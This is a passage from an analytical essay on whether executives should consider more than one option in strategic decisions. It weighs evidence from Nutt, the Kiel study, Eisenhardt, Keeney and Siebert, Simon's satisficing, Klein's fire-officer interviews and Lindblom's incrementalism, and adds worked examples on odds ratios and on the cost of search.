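Eighty-three decisions in 18 months is more than one a week. A company of that size can hardly make a large, precedent-setting commitment every week, so many of the 83 were probably modest matters that needed top management's approval. The article's title fairly calls them "top-management decisions". The word "strategic" appears in a sidebar to the McKinsey interview, in the claim that one more alternative makes "very good strategic decision making" six times more likely.

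Executives suggested the decisions that Nutt studied, and they may have preferred ones with a good story. The Kiel sample avoids this problem if the researchers included every decision the team made in those 18 months. But all the decisions came from one management team, with its own habits and its own idea of what a very good decision looks like.

### Three options against two, or two against one

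The two accounts disagree about which decisions did well, with three options beating two in nishio's notes and two beating one in Heath's version. A manager with two proposals would look for a third after reading the notes but would stop after reading Heath.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted the status quo as an option and Heath did not. The smallest number of options in nishio's notes is two. If that number excludes the status quo, the team had at least two proposals in all 83 decisions, and Heath would have had no single-option decisions to compare with. If it includes the status quo, a decision with two options is a whether-or-not decision, and both accounts describe the same result.

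| What the team had before it | Options in nishio's notes | Options as Heath counts |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, plus the status quo | 2 | 1 |
| Two proposals, plus the status quo | 3 | 2 |
| Three proposals, plus the status quo | 4 | 3 |

This is an inference from the two accounts, and one of them could be wrong. But it also fits how Heath handles Nutt's figures, counting a choice between doing something and not doing it as having one option.

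On this reading, the Kiel result concerns the step from one proposal to two and offers no support for going from two to three. The four decisions that went that far did worse, but four cases can't show much. Even if each had a one-in-three chance of a top rating, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of them got one. All four problems were also highly complex, which may account for the low ratings. nishio makes the same point about complexity and adds that four data points do not allow a statistical judgment.

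### Six times as many

Heath describes the percentage of "hits" as six times higher with two alternatives than with one, so his "six times" is a ratio of frequencies. The notes by nishio instead contain odds ratios, 7.7 in one comparison and 16.7 in another. Odds are the number of times something happens for each time it doesn't, so these ratios don't mean nearly eight and nearly seventeen times as many good decisions.

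Suppose that 5 of 100 decisions with one proposal turned out very good, and 30 of 100 decisions with two. The frequency is six times higher. The odds are 5 to 95 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, so the ratio of odds is

(30 / 70) ÷ (5 / 95) ≈ 8.1

The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare and drift apart as it becomes common, as these invented figures show.

| Very good with one proposal | Very good with two proposals | Ratio of frequencies | Ratio of odds |
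|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The odds ratios in the notes are compatible with "six times". A sixfold difference in frequency gives an odds ratio of 7.7 if about 4 percent of decisions in the weaker group and 25 percent in the stronger group were very good. It gives 16.7 if the shares were about 11 and 68 percent. But the last row of the table also has an odds ratio of 7.7, although the stronger group there has fewer than twice as many very good decisions. An odds ratio can't confirm the claim without the underlying shares.

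If decisions with two proposals were very good six times as often as decisions with one, then at most one in six single-proposal decisions can have been very good, because six times any larger share would exceed 100 percent. So by this team's standards, very good decisions were unusual when there was only one proposal, and even a modest number of them in the two-proposal group would produce a big ratio. The ratio also covers only the top rating, so it doesn't show whether the remaining decisions were decent or disastrous.

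Some later accounts report this finding less carefully. strategy+business' *Smarter Executive Decision Making Is Within Reach* stays close to the original, saying that a second option made a "very successful" rating six times more likely. But Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), on its page about the Heaths' book, says that people who considered one more alternative did "six times better" than those who considered only one. Nobody measured how much better the decisions were. If 30 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other earned the top rating, and the rest did equally well, the gap in average quality would be far smaller than six to one.

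### How much 83 decisions can support

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how uncertain the sixfold figure is. Suppose 40 decisions had one proposal and 43 had more, and that 2 of the 40 and 13 of the 43 were very good. The ratio would be about six (5 percent against 30 percent), with a standard 95 percent interval from about 1.5 to 25. If the managers had given the top rating to just one more single-proposal decision, the ratio would drop to four. The data would still favour having a second proposal, but the true ratio could be as low as two or as high as twenty.

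The calculation also treats the 83 decisions as independent, but one team in one company made them all over a year and a half, and some must have been connected. A single good product could have raised the ratings of several decisions about it, which would make the interval too narrow.

The ratings are a bigger problem. In Kiel the management team rated its own decisions, which Nutt did not let decision makers do. Managers who remember arguing over two proposals may think better of the result because of the effort they put in. They also knew by then how the company had done, and people tend to judge decisions more favorably when success followed.

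Rejected proposals may distort the comparison too. A whether-or-not decision can end in "no", and a team that wisely turned down a proposal eight years ago never saw the loss it avoided, so the refusal may seldom get the top rating. When a team chooses between two proposals, one usually goes ahead and can become a visible success. If the 83 decisions included many rejections, this alone would lower the share of very good decisions in the single-proposal group, whether or not comparing options helps.

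Ratings can capture failures that Nutt's test of use misses, because managers can recognize that a system they kept for years was a bad one. The Kiel team's judgment may be biased, but it was a judgment of how things turned out. The two studies have very different weaknesses and still found effects in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, although neither gives a trustworthy estimate of the size of the effect.

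### Older studies of how organizations decide

Most other classic field studies paid more attention to how a decision proceeded than to the number of options. The 1976 paper by Henry Mintzberg, Duru Raisinghani and André Théorêt, the source of the usual definition of a strategic decision, covers 25 decision processes. Organizations that looked for a ready-made solution typically chose from several, while those that designed their own typically developed only one. The three researchers suggested that this was because a second complete design is expensive, while a second supplier's brochure is nearly free. This pattern is more useful than an average would be, because it suggests that the number of options depends on what an extra one costs to make. But 25 cases, spread over both kinds of solution, are too few to show how common single-option decisions are in general.

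Ernest Alexander's 1979 article on the design of alternatives in organizations studied the stage at which people come up with options, before anyone formally compares them. It was a pilot study, so it could suggest how lists of options end up short, but not how often this happens.

The study of British organizations by David Hickson and colleagues, published in 1986 as *Top Decisions*, was much larger. It covered 150 decision processes, according to Martin (1996) in *Die empirische Forschung kollektiver Entscheidungsprozesse*, a German overview of research on how groups decide. The researchers recorded features including how long a decision took, how often it stalled, how much of the work happened informally, how widely people negotiated and which sources of information they used. From these they derived three types of process. Sporadic processes dealt with turbulent problems, fluid ones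 with awkward but manageable problems, and constricted ones with familiar problems. The 150 cases are among the best evidence on how top decisions unfold, but Martin does not list the number of options among the recorded features, so they help little in checking Nutt's share of single-option decisions.

The omission seems typical. Martin's overview includes a chart of what researchers on collective decisions try to explain, including participants, negotiation, power, interruptions and time. The chart has entries for the requirements that solutions must meet and the rules people use to search for them, but none for how many solutions they find. Researchers interested in power or delay had no particular reason to count options, and anyone counting them later from those researchers' case notes would face all the problems of definition that affect Nutt's count.

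### A German study that included the number of options

Martin describes one study that did record the number of options, though it combined the number with other things. A group he had belonged to at the University of Paderborn collected 31 cases in large and medium-sized companies, including car makers, banks and software houses. In each case the company was deciding how to train its staff after a change in technology. The researchers interviewed people who had taken part, wrote up each case and checked the write-up with the interviewee.

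Martin scored how far each process branched out by combining how many options the participants discussed, how openly they aired conflicts, and how intensively they worked on the problem. He then compared the scores with the decision's complexity (measured by how new the subject was to the company) and with whether the participants had conflicting interests. He used the phi coefficient, which measures the association between two yes-or-no variables and runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.68 for complexity, a strong association even with only 31 cases, and −0.40 for conflicting interests.

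The complexity result agrees with the Kiel study, where all the four-option decisions were about complex problems. If harder problems lead to longer lists of options, then a simple comparison of short and long lists also compares easy and hard problems. This may have made the longest lists in Kiel look worse than they were.

The result for conflict is harder to interpret. Martin concludes that opposing interests raise the number of options people bring into play, and he advises against suppressing such conflicts. But by his own coefficient, processes with conflict branched out less overall. He explains this by arguing that the effect depends on the problem. When a problem is complex, the parties look for arguments and evidence, which widens the discussion. When it is simple, everyone can see who would win and lose, so senior managers step in to end the quarrel quickly. However, he has only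 31 cases, and dividing them into four groups leaves few in each.

One of his cases shows how this can happen. At a car company, the finance department hired a well-known institute to teach staff to use personal computers. The finance and personnel departments had long disputed who was responsible for what, and the head of personnel found a much cheaper course. The company briefly had two options, but only because someone outside the finance department wanted to find a second. Senior management then took over the dispute and shut it down. A researcher who interviewed only the finance department might well have recorded one option.

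### Counts since 2000

The counts that books and business magazines still repeat come from the 1980s and 1990s. Newer counts may exist, perhaps in research on boards of directors, but they have not replaced the old figures in the advice that executives read.

Prinzessin zu Waldeck and Schäffer (2007) interviewed and surveyed 46 members of eight top management teams to see how the members' personalities and the diversity of their experience affected the way teams generated strategic alternatives. Their study does not establish how many options a typical decision has. Kathleen Eisenhardt's earlier study of eight microcomputer firms, *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), linked considering more alternatives with faster decisions.

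The closest thing to a newer figure comes from a survey in Bain & Company's *How organizations make great decisions*, in which 82 percent of executives said they did not routinely consider alternatives when making major strategic decisions. Bain adds that they probably compared a new course of action with the current one. So Bain, like Heath, does not count the status quo as an alternative.

Bain's figure is not directly comparable with Nutt's, because Bain asked executives about their habits and Nutt counted decisions. Nutt found more than one option in 29 percent of decisions in 1993, according to the Heaths, and in fewer than 20 percent in 1999. If every executive in Bain's survey considered alternatives in 40 percent of decisions, all of them could truthfully say they did not do so routinely, and the survey would put the share who don't at 100 percent. Answers about habits also depend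 on what executives are willing to admit. The survey shows that many executives say they don't routinely consider alternatives, but it comes from a firm that sells advice on making decisions.

Bain's article also repeats an old joke that the staff of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, always gave him three options. One led to surrender to the Soviet Union, another to thermonuclear war, and the third was the one the staff wanted. Any new count would have to allow for lists in which only one option is serious. Board papers would be a better source than interviews, because companies write them before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, and a researcher could check whether each option had a cost estimate and a named supporter. They would still omit any options the staff dropped before writing them.

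## The case for considering more options

Nutt's figures and the Kiel ratings suggest that decisions with several options turn out better, but they don't show why. The explanations come mostly from Nutt, Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford University, Chip and Dan Heath, and decision analysts such as Ralph Keeney of Duke University. Decision analysts help people spell out their aims, options and likely consequences before they choose. Eisenhardt's evidence is the most detailed, although it is mainly about the speed of decisions.

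### Eight microcomputer firms

Eisenhardt (1989) found that firms that considered more options tended to make strategic decisions faster, though researchers had generally expected extra options to slow a decision down. The study covered eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had just entered the market and demand was growing at double-digit rates.

The research team interviewed every member of each firm's top management, and asked about events (when an issue first came up, who did what next) more than opinions. The team followed one major decision at six of the firms and two at each of the others. Eisenhardt counted every distinct option that any executive mentioned, and noted whether the executives had considered them during overlapping periods or one after another. She timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.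 The firms' names are pseudonyms.

| Firm | Decision | Options | Considered | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Alliance | 4 | Together | 3 |
| Forefront | New product | 3, including the status quo | Together | 2 |
| Promise | Strategy | 3, including the status quo | Together | 4 |
| Triumph | Strategy | 4 | Together | 1.5 |
| Triumph | New product | 2 | Together | 1.5 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 2 | Together | 12 |
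| Omicron | Which new strategy | 2 | Together | 6 |
| Neutron | Alliance | 2 | One after the other | 12 |
| Alpha | New product | 2 | One after the other | 12 |
| Presidential | New product | 2 | One after the other | 18 |

Eisenhardt calls the first four firms fast and the other four slow, and gives average durations of 2.8 and 14 months. A simple average of the durations in the table is 2.4 and 12 months. Either way, the slow firms took about five times as long.

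Zap's decision began when its financial model predicted a shortage of cash. The executives considered an alliance with another company, a bank loan, more venture capital and a sale of shares to the public, and they negotiated with several possible partners at once. Their first-choice partner pulled out, so the president quickly made a deal with the second. In case that deal also failed, the firm had a line of credit ready and was prepared to go public. The whole process took three months.

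At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone for most of a year on a plan for an IBM-compatible product. When he presented it, his entire team opposed it because they thought it would stretch research and sales too thin. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he thought of a different product, an interface, and chose it without consulting anyone, though nobody had seriously analysed it. So Alpha had two options over the year but never compared them.

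The difference between fast and slow firms in the number of options is smaller than it first appears. Not counting the status quo, Forefront and Promise each had two proposals, as did every slow firm and Triumph when it chose a product. Only Zap's decision and Triumph's decision on strategy clearly involved more. Promise's executives also said they sometimes proposed options they did not support, to get ideas discussed, so some of the options may not have been serious. The groups differ more clearly in timing, since three of the four slow teams considered their options one after another and no fast team did. But the fourth slow team, Omicron, considered its options together and still spent 18 months on its two decisions.

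The teams with the most options considered no more than four and analysed each one quickly, while Alpha and Presidential each spent nine months on a single option. Eisenhardt cites laboratory research in which looking briefly at several options was an efficient strategy under time pressure.

The fast firms did better afterwards. Two of them, Zap and Forefront, went public, while among the slow firms Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell by 30 percent. Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous", because many things affect a firm's performance. The fast teams also followed current operating figures more closely, had experienced advisers, settled disagreements more actively and tied their decisions to budgets and schedules, so we can't tell from eight firms how much considering more options contributed.

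### Why another option might help

The simplest argument is that one option is hard to judge alone. Eisenhardt compares doing so to buying a car without looking at several. A team that compares options can see the strengths and weaknesses of each, and becomes more confident that it has not missed a better one. In Krakovsky (2013), a Stanford article about the Heaths' book, Chip Heath says that people with only one option "waffle" about it, which would explain why extra options could save time.

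Keeney makes a more logical version of this argument. He writes that when a company has to "decide whether to select company X" as a supplier, nobody can judge how good company X is without knowing what happens if the answer is no. The company might use another supplier, make the part itself or drop the product. This is a strong argument for considering one serious alternative to a proposal, but a much weaker one for considering five.

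Considering several options may also weaken people's attachment to any one of them. Eisenhardt draws on the psychologist Barry Staw's work on escalating commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Executives who are pursuing several options have less at stake in each, so they find it easier to drop one when bad news arrives. The chief executive with the heat pump had no other option to switch to. In his interview with Olivier Sibony, Heath describes the same danger in acquisitions, where a company comes up for sale and interested managers gather data that tends to confirm their interest. Heath and Sibony also discuss a remedy that doesn't require a second option. A month before an expected decision, a large company's acquisitions team wrote the chief executive a memo on why he might reject the deal. He could later check whether anyone had dealt with those objections.

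Another option can also be a fallback. Zap could lose its preferred partner without starting again. Presidential's executives explored one product option for nine months, and when it fell through, they took another five months to find a replacement. A fallback only works if the team puts in the effort to keep it available while pursuing its first choice, and if the two don't fail for the same reason. For example, a bank and a venture capitalist may both refuse a firm with terrible accounts.

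Executives can also combine options, as some of Nutt's managers did when they merged practices from several organizations. Zap combined three of its four options by forming an alliance to solve its immediate cash shortage, planning a later share sale and arranging bank credit as a reserve. Combining works best when options can be divided. A hospital can take one vendor's scheduling system and another's training programme, but a board can't usually buy just the best half of each of two companies.

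Keeney adds a point about the limits of choosing well. Executives can't pick an option that nobody has identified, so their choice can be no better than the best option on the list. Suppose that the value of each option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that executives always recognize the best. The average value of the best of *n* options is then 100 × *n* / (*n* + 1):

| Options | Average value of the best | Gain from the last one added |
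|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | |
| 2 | 67 | 17 |
| 3 | 75 | 8 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |

Options in real decisions are not random draws, and a manager's first idea may be better than average. Executives also sometimes choose badly from a good list. But the pattern fits advocates' advice, which is usually modest. The Heaths recommend at least two "robust" options for every decision, and the work of finding a fifth or sixth might well outweigh the gain.

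### Listing objectives before options

Keeney thinks most people notice a problem, look for something that would solve it and take the first idea that seems good enough. He wants them instead to write down what they are deciding, then what they want to achieve, and only then the options.

One of Keeney's examples is a company that sold an expensive, high-quality consumer product. Sales fell during a recession, and market research found that the price had put off former customers. The manager concluded that the company had to cut costs, and her team suggested several ways to do so and chose the one that seemed best. Sales held steady for six months, then fell again because the remaining customers, who cared less about price, noticed that the quality was worse. Within a year the company could not justify making the product. Keeney thinks the manager should have asked how to make the product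 more profitable, which would have allowed for advertising, better quality or even a higher price. He can't know that any of these would have worked in a recession. But all of the team's options were ways of cutting costs, so a longer list of the same kind would not have helped much. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly advises executives to widen the "decision frame".

Keeney then suggests using the objectives to generate options, first by asking what would achieve each one, then what would achieve pairs and larger groups, and finally by combining features of the resulting options. For example, a manufacturing manager dealing with solid waste might want to generate less waste, send less to landfill and spend less on treatment. The manager could change the production process to meet the first objective, find a buyer for the scrap to meet the second, and hire a cheaper contractor to meet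 the third. A manager who began with a contractor's brochure might have thought only of hiring a cheaper contractor.

This method depends on people knowing their objectives, and an experiment suggests that they think of only about half of them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. They then showed the students a master list of about thirty possible objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones and match these to what they had written. Any ticked item without a match was an objective the student recognized but had not thought of.

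| Decision | Students | Objectives they had listed | Objectives they only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (working executives) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The objectives students missed were important to them. In the first study, 71 percent of students had failed to list at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. In the second, the figure was 79 percent. The researchers in that study waited a week before asking for the rankings, so that students were less likely to remember which objectives were their own. More than a third had missed the objective they ranked first. The internship students were making their decision at the time and had a week to think about it, but they did no better. On a nine-point scale, they rated the objectives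 they had listed at 7.4 on average and the ones they had only recognized at 6.8.

People may tick any objective that sounds sensible, because ticking a box is easier than thinking of one. To test whether the internship students were paying attention, the researchers added a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, to the rating task. The students rated it at 2.9. This is somewhat reassuring, but it was only one item, and it does not show that the students would have acted on everything they ticked.

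In a business case from the same paper, the disk-drive maker Seagate needed common aims for about a dozen software firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14, and only one had mentioned more than half. The group later agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because one person's list will nearly always be shorter than the combined list of twelve people. But it suggests that a company can find missing objectives with little effort by asking several people separately.

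Bond and colleagues say that they have no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions. They also tested objectives and not options.

Some prompts help people list more objectives than others. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added another 4.5 after seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". A second chance alone might have produced some of these, so the next experiment gave 158 business students only one attempt. Students given headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. A third group saw four sample objectives and listed about 10.5 after an adjustment for those four, which was not reliably more than the blank-page group. Seeing part of a list can make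 the rest harder to recall, which may be why examples helped less than headings. In a third experiment, telling people that they had probably missed important objectives and asking for more also lengthened their lists without lowering the quality.

### From objectives to options

Keeney and Johannes Siebert used a similar method to test options directly. In one experiment Keeney describes, more than 200 students at a German university listed ways to get more out of an internship, then chose more from a master list of 31. On average they listed 6.7 and added 11.3. Only 44 percent had thought of the option they later ranked first.

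This is probably the first of the five studies in Siebert and Keeney's *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015). It found that people identified fewer than half of their options, and that the ones they overlooked were as good, on average, as the ones they found. In the other four studies, prompting people with objectives increased both the number and the quality of the options. This is the best evidence for any of the practices that advocates recommend.

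It is less clear how far this finding applies to companies, because the studies concerned personal decisions. The internship options included asking a supervisor for a specific project and making contact with supervisors, and a student could easily do both. Executives choosing between buying a firm and building a plant face options that compete for the same money. Students who overlooked half of their options had mostly missed extra things they could do, which is different from missing a better alternative to a large commitment.

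Keeney also tried the method on professionals. After the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, he ran a workshop on evacuating large buildings for more than thirty experts in fields such as firefighting, architecture and building codes. They first suggested 221 options without any prompting. They then listed their objectives, which Keeney and two colleagues condensed into 19, and used them to produce another 179 options. Small groups evaluated 37 of the new options, and some of the most useful, feasible and creative were ideas the experts had not known before. But there was no comparison group, and the experts might also have come up with many new ideas if they had spent a second day thinking without a list of objectives.

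Setting objectives first also did well in Nutt's cases, but his managers were not randomly assigned to do it. Experiments have tested the practice on students, and it has some support from the field, but none of this evidence comes from a trial in which some companies used it for strategic decisions and others did not.

### Two quicker practices

Listing objectives takes time, and Heath told Sibony that he and his brother wanted tools that people could use in five or ten minutes. One such tool is to imagine that the current options have vanished and ask what else is possible. Krakovsky's article gives the example of a manager deciding whether to fire an underperforming employee. Without that option, the manager might think of moving the employee to a more suitable role or finding them a mentor. The idea is that the first option takes up people's attention, so they have to put it aside to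 see others.

Krakovsky cites no test of this exercise. The nearest evidence is the 2010 experiment in which people added objectives after a warning that their list was incomplete. It suggests that people who think they have finished can often add more when pushed, but nobody in that experiment had to give up an idea they already liked. The exercise takes a few minutes, so a manager loses little by trying it.

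The other practice is to require anyone proposing an investment to submit their second choice too. Sibony, then a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, says the second choice is rarely better than the first. The benefit comes from comparing proposals across the company. Suppose head office can fund two projects. One business unit's best two would earn $10 million and $8 million, and another's would earn $5 million and $3 million. If each unit submits only its favourite, head office funds both and earns $15 million. If each submits two, head office can fund both of the first unit's projects and earn $18 million.

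The practice is useful only if head office is free to fund both of one unit's projects and none of the other's, which may be hard to do to colleagues. Managers may also submit a weak second proposal to protect their first, although a good one could bring their unit more money. Sibony says the practice "worked quite well" for companies, but he gives no figures, so this is a consultant's report rather than a test.

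## The case for a short list

Longer lists of options take more time to write and read, as when head office asks each business unit for a second proposal. Defenders of short lists start with this objection, but they also argue that experts don't need long lists and that counting options misses some of the ways organizations change.

### Good enough

In the traditional economic model, a rational person knows every available course of action, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He thought they often satisfice, meaning they look at options one after another and take the first that is good enough. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate, for example, usually plays it without looking for another. Simon estimated that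 a player looking sixteen moves ahead in the middle of a game faces about 10²⁴ possible sequences. Looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the number to examine to fewer than 100.

People raise their standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. They can also keep their standard and look for more options. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, they were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he had given them and tried to invent safer ones. So satisficing does not mean taking whatever comes first. Many of the managers Nutt studied, however, kept a disappointing idea and modified it repeatedly.

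### What another option costs

The value of stopping early depends on what another option costs. Suppose option values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of values between −1 and 1. The first option is free, each further one costs 0.25 to develop, and the executive always recognizes the best.

| Options | Expected value of the best | Gain from the last one | Value after costs |
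|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The third option brings a small net gain and the fourth a net loss, so three is the best number. Stopping at two loses only about 0.03 compared with three, while stopping at one loses 0.35. On these numbers, two to four options are all reasonable, and a single option is a mistake.

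A single option looks better if the executive can stop as soon as a good one appears. Simon's own example is a man selling his house who has to answer each offer before he sees the next. Simon showed that the best price to accept on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. In the example with the bell curve, the executive should stop at the first option worth at least *r*, the value at which the expected gain from one more option just equals its cost:

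φ(*r*) − *r* × (1 − Φ(*r*)) = 0.25

Here φ(*r*) is the height of the curve at *r* and Φ(*r*) is the share of options worth less than *r*. Solving for *r* gives about 0.35. An executive who follows this rule looks at 2.7 options on average and ends up with an average of 0.60 after costs, compared with 0.35 for one who always develops three. More than a third of these searches end with the first option, and about three-quarters end by the third. A company could therefore make many one-option decisions and still be searching sensibly.

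The rule probably wouldn't produce as many one-option decisions as Nutt found in his 1999 collection, where they made up more than 80 percent. To stop at the first option that often, each further option would have to cost about 0.95, nearly four times as much as in the example. The share would also rise if first ideas were better than average, or if Nutt's records left out options that managers had already rejected. But if executives stopped early only because they had found a good option, their one-option decisions should have turned out about as well as the others, and in Nutt's data they turned out somewhat worse.

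Simon argued that people generally don't know what it costs to discover another option, so he would not have expected anyone to solve the equation. In his example, a house seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price. An executive could similarly decide what would be good enough before seeing the first proposal.

### When drafting costs almost nothing

The example uses a single cost for developing an option, but that work includes both drafting the option and evaluating it. An AI system can draft options with almost no effort, but someone still has to work out what each one would cost and whether it would work. If drafting takes no effort, the best number of options depends on how much work it takes to evaluate each additional one.

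| Cost of evaluating each further option | Best number of options |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 10 |

If evaluation accounted for 0.20 of the original 0.25, three options would still be the right number even if drafting were free. Drafting was probably never the main expense in an acquisition, where lawyers and accountants spend months examining one company. Drafting matters more for a new product or a reorganization, where thinking of a second design may take as long as judging it.

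Executives also make mistakes when they evaluate options. If ρ is the correlation between their estimates and the true values (1 for perfect judgment, 0 for guessing), the expected true value of the option they choose is ρ times the figure in the first table, and the gain from each additional option shrinks in the same proportion. At the original cost of 0.25, the third option is worth developing only if ρ is above about 0.89, and the second only if ρ is above about 0.44. This is the best argument for considering one option, because executives who judge options poorly gain little from having more of them.

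Advocates of longer lists can fairly reply that strategic decisions involve large sums. Suppose the options for a $500 million investment typically differ in value by $40 million. A cost of 0.25 then means spending $10 million to develop one more option. If a few staff and a consultant could do it for $400,000, the cost would be 0.01, and the calculation would recommend about forty options. Nobody could use forty, which suggests that money is the wrong measure. The attention of a few senior people is scarcer, and an opportunity may disappear while they deliberate. But executives often have some attention to spare. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they use the usual grid of options and criteria mainly to produce numbers that support one course of action. They could use some of that time to look for missing options and criteria. Eisenhardt's fastest teams also tended to have more options,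 which they analysed quickly.

A quick look at many options can produce a better choice than a careful evaluation of a few. Suppose somebody drafts twenty options and an executive picks the best at a glance, with estimates that correlate only 0.5 with the true values. The expected value of the choice is 0.93, compared with 0.85 for evaluating three options perfectly. If the correlation is 0.2, the expected value falls to 0.37. Easy drafting therefore helps most when somebody can tell at a glance which options deserve more work.

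### Commanders who don't compare

Experienced people may not need a list if their first idea is usually good. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decisions where an officer could have acted differently. The officers made about four-fifths of these decisions in less than a minute.

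| How the officers decided | Most incidents | Pumping station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar kind of situation | 117 | 10 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Worked out a new course of action | 7 | 4 |

In more than 80 percent of cases, the fire officers recognized the situation as typical and knew what to do. They compared options in fewer than 12 percent. The interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first, and turned to other explanations only when an officer couldn't describe any. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the researchers recall officers insisting they had never made any decisions. One option came to mind quickly, and if it seemed viable after they had thought it through, they used it. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, the theory's most critical claim is that, with experience, the first option people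 consider is already plausible.

The study is weaker evidence for this than its percentages make it seem. The officers could rarely name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. Many of the 156 decisions may therefore have had no serious alternative. The researchers did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they found errors of judgment in some. Although the study shows how experts decide under pressure, it doesn't establish that comparing options would have made them do worse.

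Fire officers also learn from their decisions faster than executives learn from strategic ones. One officer thought his crew was hitting the source of a fire and waited for the white smoke that would show it was going out. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to doubt that he knew where the source was. An executive who buys a company may wait years for a comparable sign, and never finds out how a company they passed over would have done. Officers learn from hundreds of house fires, while many executives make only a few large acquisitions in a career.

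The pumping station fire is a closer match for a strategic decision. It took almost a week to contain, the local crews had never dealt with anything like it, nobody was clearly in charge at first, and the officers eventually brought in consultants. They compared options at 8 of the fire's 22 decision points (36 percent), against 10 of 134 (7 percent) in the other incidents. The 36 percent comes from the study's table, but its text gives about 59 percent. On either figure, the officers deliberated more, almost always in groups, when their experience didn't cover the situation. This was only one fire, but it suggests that recognition doesn't justify considering a single option in an unfamiliar decision, though it may when a retailer picks its two-hundredth shop site.

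Advocates of longer lists can accept all of this and still object that executives may misjudge their own expertise. Nutt thought that many overrated their ability to recognize a good system. But executives with only one option can borrow the fire officers' habit of checking events against their expectations. In another incident, an officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, with little effect. The house was also strangely hot and quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. He never compared two plans, but he noticed that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected. The air-conditioning company could have written down what progress it expected on the heat wheel in the first year, and might then have stopped sooner.

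Some single ideas depend little on comparison or recognition. Langley and colleagues tell the story of Edwin Land, whose three-year-old daughter asked in 1943 why she couldn't see the photograph he had just taken of her. Within an hour he had worked out how an instant camera could work. Simon later explained intuition as analysis turned into habit, and Langley and colleagues ask what habit Land could have relied on. It is a good question, but people retell Land's story because the camera worked, and they rarely tell stories about flashes of insight that ruined a company.

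### Small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), Charles Lindblom of Yale University argues that governments can manage with few options because they seldom choose once and for all. He imagines an official responsible for inflation policy. To be fully rational, the official would have to rank everything people value and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing prices and markets. A more practical official would aim to keep prices level and disregard most other values.

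Two years later, Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) described what he called the incremental method. Officials consider only a few policies, all slightly different from the present one, analyse only the differences, and expect to choose again soon. He thought governments made most policy this way, and that trying to be more comprehensive might make things worse. The federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and anyone who tried to weigh everything in it would still miss thousands of important comparisons.

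Short lists can still leave a company many possible paths when it makes a series of decisions. Ten decisions in a row, with two options each, allow 1,024 different paths, and the company can learn from each decision before making the next.

Lindblom relied on other people to notice what the officials neglected. In his example, a president and his advisers plan a large road-building programme with defence, congestion and economic development in mind. They ignore its effects on existing toll roads and on the states' shares of federal money, but representatives of the toll roads and the states raise these in Congress. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. Lindblom claims that policy as a whole can be rational even though each decision ignores something important, provided somebody attends to it later.

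This condition is hard for a company to meet. Nobody at the air-conditioning company was prepared to challenge the chief executive, and no outside group had a reason to speak up about a heat wheel that didn't work. Some choices also can't be made in small steps, because a board can't buy a tenth of a competitor's factory as a trial. And small steps may all lead in the wrong direction. Langley and colleagues point out that two bodies of research describe the same pattern of small decisions adding up to a large one, one approvingly as incrementalism and the other critically as escalating commitment. The eight years of trying new materials for the heat wheel fit either description.

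Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up well, and that the evidence on people's limited capacity for thought has grown stronger. Incrementalism has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its parts, such as searching close to the present position and adapting step by step, are thriving in fields like computer science and operations research, often combined with a rule that selects the best option found. A company can evidently stay close to what it already does and still compare three nearby moves before making one.

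### Decisions that nobody made

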